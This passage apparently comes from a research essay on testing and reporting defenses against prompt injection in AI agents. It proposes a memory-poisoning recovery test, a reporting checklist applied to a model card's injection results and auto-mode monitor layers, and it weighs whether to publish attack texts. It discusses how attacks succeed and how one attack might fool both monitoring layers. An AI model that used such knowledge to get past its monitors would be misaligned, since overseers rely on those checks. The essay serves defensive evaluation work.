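A recovery test could plant known entries, let the agent run for several sessions, and then give the store to a defender who doesn't know which entries are bad. The useful results would be:

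- how many sessions passed before anyone noticed a problem
- what share of the planted entries and their derived copies the defender removed
- how many legitimate memories the defender removed with them
- whether the attack worked again afterward

Like any other defense, the cleanup needs testing against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could spread a claim over many entries so that removing one changes little. Even perfect cleanup can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so the system still needs limits on consequential actions.

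### A reporting list

Published advice covers most of what a report needs, but it is scattered over many sources. For each item, the table cites either a recommendation or a study that shows how to do it. The last column applies each item to the prompt-injection tests of Claude Fable 5.1.

| Item | Source | What Anthropic supplies for Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Carlini and colleagues | Mostly: the attacker's goals and advantages, but not what the attacker knows about the probes |
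| Attacker effort | Pandya and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues | Partly: the number of attempts, but not the computation used to train the attacker |
| Results by stage and surface | Pulipaka and colleagues for stages; NIST for tasks | Surfaces, but not stages |
| Utility cost | Carlini and colleagues; Das and colleagues | No figure for how often the probes or auto mode block legitimate work |
| Uncertainty | *Cordon-MAS*; *Cortex* | Counts and some remarks about noise, but no intervals in the Shade and browser tables |
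| Failed attacks | Narisetty and colleagues | Failure rates, but not which approaches the attacker tried |
| Severity, persistence and recovery | NIST's definition of risk | Some information on severity, nothing on the other two |
| Untested conditions | NIST | Some, such as running without thinking, but not memory poisoning |
| Assumptions behind guarantees | Narisetty and colleagues; Jiang and colleagues | No formal guarantee, but an untested assumption about the two layers of auto mode |
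| Date of validity | NIST's advice to evaluate regularly | A publication date and a model version, but no date for a new test |

Fable 5.1's card is better than the table may suggest. Anthropic publishes a result of 56.87% for its own new model, explains where the successes came from and corrects an earlier error. A developer that ran only the static benchmark could have reported 1.0% within 15 attempts.

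The missing utility figure matters most for choosing a defense. On the stronger coding test, the probes cut the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. That would be an excellent result if the probes rarely interrupted legitimate work, but blocking a third of that work would make them a poor defense.

A report should state its assumptions even if it offers no proof. Anthropic reasons that an attack must defeat both layers of auto mode independently, because one inspects incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their errors were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. If a single explanation could fool both, the rate could be as high as 10%. A report can resolve this by giving the attack success rate for each layer alone and for the two together, under an attack aimed at both.

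Failed attacks are worth reporting because a finding that no attack succeeded is much less informative if readers can't see how much the testers tried. Reporting them also helps other teams avoid the same mistakes, as they now can with the weak adaptive attack on Progent that Narisetty and colleagues published.

NIST asks organizations to document the risks they have measured and those they will not or cannot measure. For a memory defense, the report could briefly list untested conditions, such as other memory backends, longer delays, several planted items at once and other languages. It is better to write "we tested one planted email per user" than to let readers assume the result also covers ten. In January 2025, NIST staff recommended adapting the attacks to each agent system, reporting results by task and testing repeated attempts.

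A report should give a date of validity because results can change quickly. The figures for Opus 5 changed in less than six weeks, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 ten weeks after the September card. A fixed expiry date would be arbitrary, so the report should instead name the events that call for a new test, such as a change of model, memory backend, tools or fallback rules, or the publication of a stronger attack.

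### Should researchers publish the attacks?

Publishing attack details lets others check the result. Jiang and colleagues found the missing update in the two-label policy because they could run the published code. Sunil and colleagues could test MINJA against a fuller memory because its method was public. But the Shade results don't include the attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether the 90.93% reflects a few unusual tricks or a general weakness. They also can't try to improve on the attacks that failed against auto mode.

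But criminals can also use a working attack text, often without changing it, as the replays by Jain and colleagues showed. Removing the text from the paper gives only limited protection, because AI coding assistants can help an attacker write a new one. Still, writing one takes some work, which gives a fix time to reach the product's users.

Publishing attacks can also make a test less useful, because developers can train on them, and a high score is then weak evidence of resistance to new attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude models have "saturated most public benchmarks" for prompt injection, and it retired one benchmark because the scores were near the maximum. For its browser test, it uses environments that are never included in the models' training. Keeping a test private helps prevent this problem, but it also means that only the developer can judge the test.

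Researchers can avoid much of the conflict by treating the parts of an attack separately. The threat model, scoring rule, search budget, list of failed approaches and logs with attack texts removed help other testers a great deal while giving criminals little help. But if an attack text works against a product in use, researchers can give it to the developer and outside evaluators first, then publish it after a fix or on a date agreed in advance.

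Whether to publish the search code is the hardest decision, because the code helps attackers and defenders about equally. For a research prototype that nobody uses, publishing it is clearly worthwhile, because there are no users to harm and other teams need it to test the next version. For a deployed assistant with no fix expected, giving independent testers controlled access seems better. The access agreement should let them publish results that are bad for the defense, because otherwise the public report may contain only the attacks that failed.
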